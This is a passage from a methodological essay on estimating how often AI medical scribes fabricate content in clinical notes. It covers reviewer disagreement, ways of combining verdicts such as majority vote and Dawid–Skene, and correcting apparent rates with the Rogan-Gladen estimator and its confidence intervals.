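| **Majority of 50** | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |

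If 2 of 100 deaths were preventable, a single reviewer can miss at most 2 but has 98 chances to raise a false alarm, so the errors don't cancel out. With three reviewers, a false alarm counts only if at least two of them raise it. This lowers the false alarm rate from 8% to 1.8%, but the estimated number of preventable deaths is still 73% too high. In simulations based on data from studies of preventable deaths, Hayward, Heisler and colleagues (2007) found that a majority vote of three reviewers can overestimate the rate by 50% to 100%, compared with a reliable measure such as 50 reviewers per case.

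Lucian Leape, a co-author of the Institute of Medicine report, objected to the 2001 study in *How Many Medical Error Deaths Are There Really* (Leape, 2001). He pointed out that only 62 of the 111 deaths had more than one review and that the 6% came to seven patients. He also considered it indefensible to discount an error because the patient would soon have died anyway. He was right that the 0.5% figure can mislead, since it combines a correction for inconsistent reviewers with a judgement about the patients' prospects.

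Manaseki-Holland and colleagues later separated the two by reanalysing the same American deaths without the three-month condition. They also added 191 deaths from hospitals in England and Wales, all with at least two reviews. In about 9% of the individual reviews in each country, the reviewer rated the death as probably or definitely preventable. After a statistical model removed the differences between reviewers, less than 1% of deaths still met that standard. The result depends on the model, but it suggests that inconsistent reviewing can produce most of a count of preventable deaths.

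A majority vote also helps with fabrications. The reviewer in the first worked example reported a rate of 3.2% when the true rate was 1.5%. If three such reviewers made independent mistakes and the majority decided, they would flag about 14.6 sentences in 1,000, close to the true 15. If a sentence counted as fabricated when any one of them flagged it, the apparent rate would rise to about 7.3%.

Real reviewers' mistakes, however, are not independent. Many reviewers would be tempted to flag a line such as "Likely heart failure", while few would flag a correct blood pressure. In Patient Safety Alert's *New report confirms quality problems are extensive* (2001), Hayward said that many of the supposed errors in his study were differences of opinion. Adding reviewers establishes what most of them think about such a case, but it can't correct a mistake they all share. Kobewka, van Walraven and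 colleagues acknowledge a shared bias in *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital* (2017). Every reviewer knew that the patient had died, which may have made any lapse in care look more important.

The number of reviewers needed depends on reliability, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between cases. The reliability of a single review was 0.27 in the British data and 0.23 in the American data, and Kobewka and colleagues found only 0.14. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues calculate that if a single review has a reliability of about 0.25, an evaluator would have to average 12 independent reviews of one death to reach 0.8. Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and Te (2019) reviewed 23 studies in *Ranking Hospitals Based on Preventable Hospital Death Rates* and put the number at eight or more. In the English study *Avoidability of hospital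 deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios*, reliability was only moderate even though the reviewers had training, a standard form and access to expert advice.

Checking a note against a recording should be easier than judging how a patient would have fared with different care, so it may need fewer reviewers. The double-reviewed sample will show how far this is true. An evaluator who wants only the overall fabrication rate also doesn't need a reliable verdict on every sentence, because formulas can correct the rate for reviewers' errors.

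### Scoring the whole note instead

Some evaluators ask clinicians to score a note's overall quality instead of counting errors. A common tool is the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument, or PDQI-9, in which raters give a note one to five points for each of nine qualities, including accuracy, thoroughness, organisation and conciseness. The evidence for it was limited from the start. *Assessing Electronic Note Quality Using the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9)*, the 2012 paper that tested the nine-item version, used three sets each of admission notes, progress notes and discharge summaries, with 31 physicians as raters.

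In *The 9-Item Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9) score is not useful*, Walker, Wang and colleagues (2017) tested the instrument on 220 notes from an Australian emergency department. Human scribes had helped to write half of them. Two doctors or nurses rated each note without knowing whether a scribe had helped. The correlation between the two raters' scores was 0.07, so one rater's score barely predicted the other's. The scores also failed to distinguish good notes from poor ones.

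Yet the nine items had an internal consistency of 0.93, meaning that a rater who gave a note a high mark for one quality tended to give it high marks for the others. A good instrument can produce this result, but so can raters who form a general impression and repeat it nine times, even if their impressions have little to do with the note. Some raters were also consistently harsher than others. If most of the notes were about equally good, that would have lowered the correlation too, but the scores would still be no more useful for choosing between scribes.

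Suki, a company that sells AI scribes, reported similar trouble in a 2026 white paper by Gupta, *One score, nine dimensions, zero signal*. The paper describes a test of the PDQI-9 on 84 paired notes from four specialties, written by two language models. The raters could not agree on what counted as a hallucination, and their ratings of accuracy were unreliable. The raters' consistency also varied with the model that wrote the note. A formatting bug in the data at first hid the worst of the disagreement.

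Gupta argues that a well-organised note can hide an incorrect dose. The arithmetic supports this. If a rater notices the wrong dose and lowers the accuracy mark from 5 to 2, the total falls from 45 to 42. Another note could lose the same three points for being wordy and slightly untidy. A rater without the recording might not notice the error.

Suki has an interest in replacing the standard tool, since Fierce Healthcare's *As AI scribe adoption grows, researchers at Suki challenge the industry's quality playbook* reports that the company is exploring its own rubric. The findings also pose a problem for anyone who counts errors. "Hallucination" is not one of the PDQI-9's nine qualities, so overall scoring alone can't explain why the raters disagreed over that word. Suki's researchers concluded that newer tools, including some that check individual facts, still have low reliability. An evaluator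 who counts fabrications sentence by sentence at least has a record of which sentences the reviewers disagreed about, and can check those against the recording.

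## When trained reviewers still disagree

Even with a codebook, training and a good recording, two reviewers will give different verdicts on some sentences. One of them may have made a mistake, such as missing a remark or clicking the wrong box. The codebook may not cover the case, so each reviewer applies their own rule. Or the encounter may be ambiguous, and careful reviewers can reasonably differ. These problems need different remedies, so it helps to identify the cause of a disagreement before combining the verdicts.

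### Slips, gaps in the rule and ambiguous encounters

Suppose the man with the twisted ankle returns for a third visit, and two reviewers split on three lines of the draft.

The draft includes "Able to bear weight". The patient said this nine minutes in, but one reviewer missed it. The draft also includes "Advised to avoid sport", but the doctor mentioned only football. One reviewer considers this a fair paraphrase and the other an invention, and the codebook doesn't cover statements that broaden what someone said. Finally, the draft includes "Reports ankle giving way". When the doctor asked about this, the patient replied, "Not really. Well, once on the stairs, but I think I just tripped."

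Disagreements caused by slips tend to be scattered across all kinds of statement, and a reviewer who reads the same note again may not repeat the slip. When the rule has a gap, disagreements cluster on one kind of statement, such as broadened statements, and the same reviewer does the flagging each time. When a remark is truly ambiguous, reviewers still disagree after listening to it again, and additional reviewers split too.

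An evaluator can sort disagreements by replaying the passage to both reviewers without telling them who gave which verdict. If one reviewer changes their mind straight away, their first verdict was probably a slip. If neither does, the evaluator can ask each to name the codebook rule they applied. Different answers, or no answer, suggest a gap in the codebook. Any remaining passages are probably ambiguous.

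If a reviewer made a slip, correcting the verdict is enough, although frequent slips suggest that reviewers are tired or rushed. If the disagreement exposed a gap in the rules, the evaluator needs to add a rule and have someone recheck every sentence of that type, including those on which the reviewers agreed. In the case of the ankle giving way, a new rule would only hide the problem. The evaluator could instead ask the doctor what the man meant, if the visit was recent, or record that the reviewers disagreed.

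### How far clinicians agree

A gap in the rule can leave reviewers agreeing hardly more often than chance. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted errors in chatbot answers to medical questions and asked 12 reviewers whether each error would change the patient's diagnosis or management. Five were doctors, and the others were medical students, physiotherapists and a pharmacist. Two people judged each of 117 errors, and they agreed on 81 (69.2%). About 80% of all the verdicts were "yes", and two people who said yes that often at random would agree about 68% of the time.

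Most of the disagreement concerned four of the 13 types of error: invented evidence, overconfidence, additional diagnoses and unnecessary urgency. Without those four, agreement rises to 84%. The sample contained nine errors of each type, so the reviewers must have agreed on only 13 of the 36 errors of these types. Farrow and colleagues suggest that the question doesn't suit these errors. An invented study may make a doctor more confident in a treatment without changing the treatment, and it is unclear how a reviewer should answer the question in that case. The explanation is plausible, though dropping the types with the least agreement after seeing the results was bound to raise the figure. The reviewers were also judging how much a planted error mattered, so the result applies more to severity grades than to judgments of whether a sentence is a fabrication.

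For fabrications themselves, *CARE* includes a small but useful comparison. Two clinicians independently checked AI-written summaries sentence by sentence against their sources.

| | Visit summaries | Hospital-stay summaries |
|---|---|---|
| **Summaries** | 15 | 16 |
| **Sentences** | 465 | 228 |
| **Flagged by both clinicians** | 24 | 4 |
| **Flagged by only one** | 12 | 10 |
| **Cohen's kappa** | 0.79 | 0.42 |

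The clinicians agreed fairly well on the visits and much less well on the hospital stays. Hospital records are longer, so a reviewer can more easily miss the passage that supports a sentence, but with 14 flagged sentences, much of the difference could be due to chance. The disagreements matter more when reviewers judge whole summaries. For the hospital stays, the clinicians gave the same verdict on 96% of sentences but agreed on whether a summary contained any hallucination in only 10 of 16 cases.

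When reviewers disagree, whether a product passes a test can also depend on whose labels are used. The software in the same paper flags probable omissions from a summary, and the researchers wanted it to miss no more than 15% of omissions on average. On the visit summaries, it missed 6.7% according to one clinician's labels and 21.0% according to the other's.

### Turning several verdicts into one

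Three reviewers, Asha, Ben and Carla, check the same 1,000 sentences.

| Who flagged the sentence | Sentences |
|---|---|
| **Asha, Ben and Carla** | 8 |
| **Asha and Ben** | 4 |
| **Asha and Carla** | 3 |
| **Ben and Carla** | 1 |
| **Asha only** | 18 |
| **Ben only** | 4 |
| **Carla only** | 2 |
| **Nobody** | 960 |

The same verdicts from three reviewers can give fabrication rates that differ five-fold, depending on how many reviewers must flag a sentence for it to count as fabricated. If one is enough, 40 sentences count, a rate of 4.0%. The rate is 1.6% if a majority must flag the sentence and 0.8% if all three must.

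In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) had medical professionals, medical students and AI researchers look for factual errors in chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. Between two and eight people read each answer. At least one reader flagged an error in 408 of 1,741 sections (23%), but the readers were unanimous about an error in only six (0.3%).

The results under both rules depend on the number of reviewers. Adding a reviewer can't lower the number of sections flagged by at least one reviewer, and it can't raise the number flagged by all of them. A study with two reviewers and a study with five are therefore not comparable under either rule, even if the reviewers are equally good.

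Counting every statement that at least one reviewer flagged is useful for finding candidates to re-examine, but as a final count it includes every reviewer's false alarms. Requiring unanimity gives a cautious minimum, since a fabrication is left out if even one reviewer misses it. A majority vote is a reasonable compromise if the reviewers are about equally accurate.

Reviewers can also discuss the sentences they disagree on. This works well for slips, since the reviewer who heard the man say he could bear weight can play the remark to the other. It is riskier for ambiguous remarks, where the more senior or more stubborn reviewer may simply win.

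An expert can decide instead, but an expert is still one more reviewer. Cecil and Freedman sent disputed sections to medical experts and professional fact-checkers. Two medical experts agreed on 81% of the sections they both saw, and two fact-checkers agreed on 67%. When the experts agreed, they nearly always agreed that a section contained an error; both found no error in only 2 of 114 cases.

### Weighting reviewers by their accuracy

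A majority vote gives Asha's flag the same weight as Carla's, although Asha flags more than twice as many sentences. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for weighting reviewers when nobody knows the right answers. The Dawid–Skene method starts with a guess about which sentences are fabricated and uses it to estimate how accurate each reviewer is. It then uses those estimates to work out which sentences are probably fabricated, and repeats the two calculations until the results stop changing.

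As a first guess, the majority vote labels 16 sentences as fabricated and 984 as sound. Asha flagged 15 of the 16, Ben 13 and Carla 12. Of the 984, Asha flagged 18, Ben 4 and Carla 2. These counts give a first estimate of each reviewer's sensitivity and specificity.

The next step is to go back to the sentences. Take one that only Asha flagged. If it is fabricated, the chance of this pattern is

15/16 × 3/16 × 4/16 ≈ 0.044

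because Asha caught it and the other two missed it. If it is sound, the chance is

18/984 × 980/984 × 982/984 ≈ 0.018

because Asha raised a false alarm and the others didn't. The pattern is more likely for a fabricated sentence, but fabricated sentences are only 1.6% of the total. Bayes' rule combines the two facts:

(0.016 × 0.044) / (0.016 × 0.044 + 0.984 × 0.018) ≈ 0.04

The sentence therefore has about a 4% chance of being fabricated. The same calculation gives every other sentence a probability too.

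The analyst then estimates the reviewers' accuracy again, using these probabilities instead of the yes-or-no guesses. A sentence with a probability of 0.04 counts as 0.04 of a fabrication and 0.96 of a sound sentence. The analyst uses the new accuracies to recalculate the probabilities, then repeats both steps.

| | Asha | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sensitivity, first round** | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
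| **Sensitivity, final** | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| **Chance that a lone flag is right, first round** | 4% | 5% | 7% |
| **Chance that a lone flag is right, final** | 8% | 12% | 18% |

Carla misses more fabrications than Asha but rarely raises a false alarm, so a flag from her alone is stronger evidence of fabrication than one from Asha alone. The final probabilities add up to about 18 fabrications, or 1.8%, slightly more than the majority found. When there are more categories than "fabricated" and "sound", the method works the same way but estimates how often each reviewer mistakes each category for each of the others.

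The arithmetic assumes that reviewers' mistakes are independent once the truth about a sentence is fixed, and that every fabrication is equally hard to spot. If Asha and Ben misread the codebook in the same way, their agreement makes both look accurate, and Carla looks careless for applying the rule correctly. The method also assumes that each sentence has one right answer. It would give "Reports ankle giving way" a probability even though a better recording couldn't settle the matter.

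### Adjudicators who see a model's reasons

People who search for errors miss many of them, so some researchers now use a language model to suggest sentences for a second look. The model usually gives a reason for each suggestion, and the reason may affect the adjudicator's verdict.

In the chatbot study, 834 sections went to adjudication. The first readers had disagreed about 402 of them. In another 389, only GPT-5 had reported an error. The medical experts found errors in 692 sections and the fact-checkers in 596. By the experts' verdicts, about 40% of all the sections contained an error, compared with the 23% that at least one first reader had flagged. A typical first reader had caught only about a fifth of the errors. (The 40% says little about ordinary chatbots, because about a quarter of the answers came from a model with instructions to insert a mistake.)

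Some of those misses occurred because the two groups followed different rules, not because the first readers made mistakes. For example, the first readers were told they did not have to check references, while the medical experts could count a wrong or non-existent publication as a minor error.

Each expert judged a section alone before reading the comments from the first readers and GPT-5. Experts reported an error in 65% of verdicts at first and 85% after reading the comments. Of that 20-point increase, 8 points came from experts who had first seen no error and 12 from experts who had said they needed to do more research. The total could only rise, because a verdict counted as an error if the expert reported one either before or after reading the comments. An expert who withdrew a false alarm after reading them would not have lowered the total. Still, experts had reported most of the errors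 before they saw the comments.

The evidence from *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) is harder to interpret. The paper re-examined two older collections of news summaries, which human annotators had already labelled as hallucinated or consistent with the source article. In SummEval, a summary was labelled hallucinated if any of three experts gave it less than full marks for consistency. QAGS-C used the majority judgment of three annotators on each sentence. The researchers had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash judge the same summaries, then sent cases where the two models and the old label did not all agree to two human adjudicators, who saw the old label, each model's reason and the exact words it had flagged.

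After adjudication, the share of summaries labelled as hallucinated rose from 18.4% to 20.5% in SummEval and from 51.9% to 56.2% in QAGS-C. The SummEval figure understates the change because the adjudicators reviewed only 100 of the 242 disputed summaries. If the labels of the other 142 had changed in the same proportions, the share would have reached about 23.5%. More labels changed than the overall rate suggests, because changes in opposite directions partly cancelled out. Of the 100 SummEval summaries reviewed, 56 changed from consistent to hallucinated and 22 changed from hallucinated to consistent.

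Across both collections, the adjudicators accepted 72 of the 78 hallucinations that a model reported and the old labels omitted. They were much less willing to clear a summary: they removed the old "hallucinated" label in 28 of the 63 cases where at least one model reported no hallucination.

Atasoy and colleagues think the models caught subtle errors that the original annotators had overlooked. This is quite possible, because a quoted phrase shows the adjudicator exactly where to look and is easy to check against a short news article. The adjudicators also kept a flag against at least one model's advice in 35 cases, so they weren't simply deferring to the models.

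But persuasion could also explain the same numbers. An adjudicator who reads a confident explanation of why a phrase is unsupported may see a problem where they otherwise would not have. The two adjudicators were also computer scientists on the research team, and they worked from their own definitions of hallucination. If they still disagreed after discussion, the majority of five labels decided the outcome, and two of those labels came from the models under test. No group of adjudicators judged the same summaries without the reasons, so the study can't separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of a second look.

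An evaluator of AI scribes could test, with little extra work, whether a model's reasons for flagging a sentence persuade adjudicators to call it fabricated. Half of the adjudicators, chosen at random, would see the model's reasons, and the other half would see only the disputed sentence and the recording. The evaluator could also take accurate sentences from summaries of simulated visits and attach plausible but false reasons for flagging them. If adjudicators who see the false reasons flag those sentences more often than adjudicators who see none, persuasion accounts for some of the rise in the fabrication rate when adjudicators see the model's reasons.

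The risk is probably greater with clinical notes than with news summaries. A model's argument that a sentence is sound can include the time in the recording when someone said it, and the adjudicator can listen to those few seconds. But to check a claim that nobody mentioned chest pain, the adjudicator has to listen to the whole visit, and one with 50 more sentences to review may accept the claim without checking.

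### One number or the whole spread of opinion

Adjudication and the Dawid–Skene method both replace a disagreement with one answer. Barbara Plank, a researcher in language processing, argued in a 2022 paper that this is often a mistake. According to Atasoy and colleagues' summary of her argument, labels for language data often reflect natural variation among people, which researchers should model instead of suppressing. For a set of clinical notes, that could mean reporting how many sentences got one, two or three flags, as well as the number labelled "fabricated".

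The extra detail can change a decision. Suppose Asha, Ben and Carla also check 1,000 sentences from a second scribe.

| | First scribe | Second scribe |
|---|---|---|
| **Three flags** | 8 | 12 |
| **Two flags** | 8 | 4 |
| **One flag** | 24 | 8 |
| **Rate if any flag counts** | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| **Rate by majority** | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| **Rate if all must agree** | 0.8% | 1.2% |

The two scribes have the same fabrication rate when a majority of reviewers decides. But the first writes more sentences that reviewers disagree about, while the second writes more that every reviewer considers fabricated. A hospital worried about blatant fabrications would prefer the first, even though its rate is higher if one reviewer's flag is enough to count a sentence as fabricated.

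The practical argument for a single rate is that a hospital has to choose one product, and a regulator that sets a limit has to determine whether a scribe exceeds it. If a vendor can pick from three rates after seeing the results, it will advertise the lowest. Fox and colleagues advise buyers to ask for "an error rate, under what instrument?", and the rule for combining verdicts is part of the instrument. An evaluator can satisfy both sides by choosing that rule before the review starts, using it for the headline rate, and publishing the counts of flags alongside.

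Plank's argument is also much stronger for ambiguous remarks than for other disagreements. If a patient denies having chest pain and two of three reviewers miss it, a note that lists chest pain is still wrong, and scoring it as one-third fabricated would count the two reviewers' mistakes as valid judgments. Evaluators should therefore correct such mistakes and fill gaps in the codebook before they treat the remaining disagreement as a real difference of opinion.

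## Correcting the rate when reviewers' error rates are known

An evaluator who knows the reviewers' sensitivity and specificity can use a formula to correct the overall fabrication rate without settling each disputed verdict. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which showed that the share of people who test positive for a disease is a bad estimate of the share who have it. Similarly, the share of sentences that a reviewer flags is a bad estimate of the share that are fabricated.

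### From the apparent rate to the true rate

Some of a reviewer's flags fall on fabricated sentences and the rest on sound ones. If *A* is the apparent rate, *T* the true rate, *Se* the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity, then:

*A* = *T* × *Se* + (1 − *T*) × (1 − *Sp*)

*A* = *T* × (*Se* + *Sp* − 1) + (1 − *Sp*)

*T* = (*A* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

The last line is the Rogan-Gladen estimator. Its numerator is the apparent rate minus the share of sentences the reviewer would flag in flawless notes. Its denominator is the gap between the reviewer's flag rates for fabricated and sound sentences. If the gap is zero, the reviewer does no better than guessing, so the flags contain no information about the true rate.

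The reviewer in the first worked example had a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98, and reported 3.17% when the true rate was 1.5%. The formula gives (0.0317 − 0.02)/0.78, which is 1.5%. A reviewer with the same sensitivity but a specificity of 0.95 would report 6.1%, and about 80% of the flags would be false. The formula still recovers 1.5% if the evaluator knows the specificity is 0.95.

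An apparent rate can also be too low. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply the estimator to language models that grade other models' answers in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, and calculate the true rate at which the bias changes direction. For the reviewer with a specificity of 0.98, the apparent rate is too high when the true rate is below 9.1% and too low when it is above that.

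The formula also works in reverse. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts a limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the rate that an imperfect judge reports. If a hospital accepts fabrications in at most 1% of sentences, the matching limit on the share this reviewer flags is 0.02 + 0.78 × 0.01, or about 2.8%. A scribe with an apparent rate of 2.5% would probably meet the hospital's limit, even though 2.5% is well over 1%.

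### How a small error in specificity changes the result

In practice, the evaluator has only an estimate of the specificity. The table shows the corrected rate for an apparent rate of 3.17% if the evaluator assumes the correct sensitivity but a different specificity.

| Assumed specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| **0.99** | 2.7% |
| **0.985** | 2.1% |
| **0.98 (correct)** | 1.5% |
| **0.975** | 0.9% |
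| **0.97** | 0.2% |
| **0.96** | −1.1% |

An error of one percentage point in the specificity can almost double the estimate or reduce it nearly to zero. Errors in sensitivity matter much less. Assuming a sensitivity of 0.60 instead of 0.80 raises the estimate only to 2.0%, and assuming perfect sensitivity lowers it only to 1.2%. Near the correct values, an error in specificity moves the estimate about 66 times as far as an equal error in sensitivity, because there are about 66 sound sentences for every fabricated one.

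The education software company MagicSchool found the same imbalance when it used language models to check its own AI products. Its account of the work, *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026), concludes that once real failures become rare, even a 1% false positive rate produces false alarms that far outnumber them.

A negative estimate means that the reviewer flagged fewer sentences than the assumed specificity predicts for flawless notes. This could be due to chance, or the assumed specificity could be wrong. Many analysts replace the negative number with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this when using GPT-5.4 to decide whether comments from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. The model had correctly rejected 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs in a test, a specificity of 0.968, so the researchers set the corrected rate to zero whenever the model's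 apparent rate fell below 3.2%. But with only 94 pairs, the 95% interval for the specificity runs from about 0.91 to 0.99, so the right threshold could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%.

A corrected rate of zero is easy to misread as proof that a scribe never fabricates. Flor, Weiß and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* that when the observed rate conflicts with the assumed error rates like this, it may be better not to correct it until someone has checked the error rates.

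The formula does not help if a reviewer flags nothing. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, describe an automatic check on their company's food-ordering chatbot that flagged none of 100 conversations, in which people found 23 distinct defects. With an apparent rate of zero and no false alarms, the formula returns zero for any sensitivity above zero. In another batch, the check caught 2 of 9 recurring problems, but that 22% is a share of problems, so it can't be used to correct a rate per conversation. Similarly, an evaluator can't use reviewers' sensitivity for whole notes to correct a fabrication rate for sentences.

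### Including the reviewers' test in the interval

The size of the test that measures a reviewer's sensitivity and specificity affects the confidence interval as much as the number of notes does. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give the formula for the variance:

Variance of *T* = [*A*(1 − *A*)/*n* + *T*²*Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m* + (1 − *T*)²*Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*r*] / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)²

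Here *n* is the number of sentences reviewed, *m* is the number of fabricated sentences in the test and *r* is the number of sound ones.

Suppose the reviewer reads 190 notes containing about 5,500 sentences. With the earlier design effect of 2.4, they carry about as much information as 2,300 independent sentences. In the test, the reviewer flags 80 of 100 fabricated sentences and 10 of 500 sound ones. The corrected rate is 1.5%, with a 95% interval from −0.3% to 3.3%. The interval around the uncorrected rate is much narrower, from 2.5% to 3.9%, but it doesn't contain the true rate.

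Nearly three quarters of the variance comes from the 500 sound test sentences, and less than 1% from the 100 fabricated ones. With 5,000 sound sentences in the test, the interval would shrink to between 0.4% and 2.6%. Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing a fixed number of test items between the two kinds would give about 10 sound sentences for each fabricated one here. Their rule assumes a nearly perfect judge, though, and minimising the variance directly gives about 23 to one.

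In an HIV survey that Edwards and colleagues use as an example, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid test. The equivalent group, the uninfected people used to estimate the test's specificity, was too small. It came from another study and had only 32 people, one of whom tested positive. The corrected rate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. It would have been 5.7% if none of the 32 had tested positive, and below zero if two had.

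A Bayesian analysis avoids impossible values by describing each unknown with a probability distribution, usually a beta distribution, which covers only values from 0 to 1. A reviewer who passes 490 of 500 sound sentences has a specificity described by Beta(491, 11), where the two numbers are the passes and the false alarms, each plus one. The true rate often starts with a flat distribution, which treats every value as equally likely. Software then finds which combinations of true rate, sensitivity and specificity best fit the flags. Ausvet, an animal health consultancy, offers a free calculator that accepts beta distributions for sensitivity and specificity.

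Flor and colleagues compared the methods on almost a million simulated data sets. Older intervals, most of which treat sensitivity and specificity as known exactly, contained the true rate much less often than the intended 95%. The Bayesian interval and a newer conventional one by Lang and Reiczigel, which Lee and colleagues also use, both performed well. However, the simulated true rates were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, so few were as low as 1% or 2%.

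For rare events, even careful methods can give quite different intervals. In a 2020 survey in Santa Clara County, California, 50 of 3,330 people (1.5%) tested positive for coronavirus antibodies. The test's estimated false positive rate was about 0.5%, but if the true rate was 1.5%, every positive result could have been false. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) reports that the survey's revised interval was 0.7% to 1.8%, while a Bayesian analysis by Gelman and Carpenter gave 0.3% to 2.1%. Another Bayesian analysis, *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020), gave 0.09% to 3.51%.

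### What flags on physicians' notes can reveal

An evaluator can roughly estimate how often reviewers raise false alarms by having them review notes that people wrote. Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, collected the data for such a check, although they did not use it to correct their rates. All of them had commercial relationships with Suki, whose AI scribe they were testing.

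The researchers started with 930 recorded outpatient visits from October 2024 and excluded recordings that could identify the patient or were very short, unintelligible or not in English. From the remaining 126, they chose 97 visits in five specialties. Suki's software wrote a note for each visit, and a physician from the same specialty, who had not been at the visit, wrote another from the recording and transcript. Two clinicians with access to the recording then scored both notes using a modified PDQI-9. The researchers labelled the notes "Model 1" and "Model 2", so the clinicians did not know that a person had written one of them.

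The physicians' notes scored slightly higher overall, at 4.25 out of 5 compared with 4.20 for the AI notes. They were more accurate and concise, while the AI notes were more thorough and better organised. The reviewers preferred the AI note in 47% of comparisons and the physician's in 39%. Preferences varied widely by specialty, but one physician wrote all the non-AI notes in each specialty, so the variation may partly reflect how well that physician writes.

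The reviewers reported hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes. Both figures come from one yes-or-no question, "Are any inaccuracies due to hallucinated content?" The paper does not explain how it combined the two reviewers' answers. Their reported agreement on the question was high (0.94, where 1 is perfect), but agreement doesn't show whether their answers were correct.

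Suppose the reviewers caught every hallucination. If every flag on a physician's note was a false alarm, their specificity for whole notes would be 0.80, and the corrected rate for the AI notes would be (0.31 + 0.80 − 1)/0.80, or about 14%. If every flag on a physician's note was correct and the reviewers raised no false alarms on the AI notes either, the AI rate would stay at 31%. If half the flagged physicians' notes contained a hallucination, the corrected AI rate would be about 22%.

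The lowest figure is unlikely, because studies with concealed recordings found that physicians do document things that did not happen. The highest is also doubtful, because the question had no codebook, so a reviewer could have flagged a reasonable inference as a hallucination.

The gap between the two kinds of note varies less than either rate. It is 11 percentage points if all the flags are correct and 14 if all those on physicians' notes are false. But both figures hold only if the reviewers were equally accurate on both kinds of note. The AI notes' lower conciseness scores suggest that those notes were longer, which would give reviewers more chances to raise a false alarm. If reviewers wrongly flagged the same share of sentences in both sets, and the AI notes were about two thirds longer, false alarms alone could produce rates of 20% and 31%.

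To settle the question, adjudicators would need to find the passage behind each flag, in both the AI notes and the physicians' notes, and check it against the recording. If the percentages are shares of the 97 notes in each set, they would have to check about 19 physicians' notes and 30 AI notes. They would also need to search a random sample of unflagged notes for hallucinations the reviewers missed. Counting the sentences in each note would show how much of the gap could come from the AI notes being longer.

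### Where the error rates come from

Evaluators can measure sensitivity by planting errors in notes they have already checked. Biro and colleagues used this design to study AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. According to PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians each edited 18 drafts, 4 of which contained errors. That gives 80 chances to catch an error, but they come from only four different drafts, so the results could change a lot with another four.

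The alternative is for an expert panel to check a random sample of the sentences that reviewers have judged. These are real sentences, so nobody has to guess what a realistic error looks like. But at a true rate of 1.5%, the panel would have to check about 6,700 sentences to find 100 fabrications. A sensible compromise is to plant the fabrications and take the sound sentences from real notes, where they are plentiful. The panel then spends most of its effort measuring specificity, which affects the corrected rate more than sensitivity does.

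The correction can only be as accurate as the panel. Suppose the panel misses a fifth of the fabrications, and the reviewer is as likely to flag those as any others. Some of the reviewer's correct flags would then count as false alarms, lowering the measured specificity from 0.98 to 0.978. The corrected rate would be 1.2% instead of 1.5%, the same rate the panel would have found by checking everything itself.

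### When the error rates don't carry over

The Rogan-Gladen estimator is especially useful for rare events because the test set can have a different fabrication rate from the real notes. Lee and colleagues show that this works as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. An evaluator could therefore test reviewers on a set in which half the sentences are fabricated and use the results to correct a rate of 1% or 2%.

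Reviewers' accuracy can change with the fabrication rate, though. In a laboratory experiment described in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only 1% did. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, radiologists also missed a larger share of cancers during routine screening than in a test where cancers were much more common. The effect is hard to remove, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

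A reviewer who rarely finds a fabrication may start to miss more of them and raise fewer false alarms. If specificity was 0.97 in the test but rises to 0.98 on real notes, the formula will subtract too much for false alarms and give an estimate of 0.2% when the true rate is 1.5%.

The screening study suggests a remedy. The researchers slipped their test cases into the radiologists' normal work, which raised the share of cancers only from about 0.3% to 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing. An evaluator could add 50 fabrications to the 5,500 sentences and exclude them from the final count. Reviewers would then encounter a fabrication rate of about 2.4% instead of 1.5%, which is much closer to the real rate than the 50% in a test set where half the sentences are fabrications.

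Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones. Changing "left knee" to "right knee" creates a clear contradiction, while a scribe's own error may be a plausible sentence about something nobody discussed. If reviewers catch 95% of planted errors but only 60% of real ones, the corrected rate will be about 0.9% when the true rate is 1.5%.

Evidence on how well such tests transfer comes mostly from automated detectors. Belikova and Rykov (2026) argue in *Mycelium* that a detector's score applies to a particular test, and that how the errors arose is part of that test. In *HalluGen* (2025), where a score of 0.5 would mean guessing, a detector of invented detail in restored images scored 0.91 on synthetic errors that conflicted with the original data, 0.77 on synthetic errors that did not, and 0.73 on real errors.

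Sensitivity transferred better in *HalluPeer* (2026), where a detector trained only on planted errors in scientific peer reviews caught all 20 real errors in a set of 1,161 reviews. However, its false positive rate was 22.1%. If each real error was in a different review, the detector would have raised about 250 false alarms. That many would make it a poor tool for estimating how often a rare event occurs.

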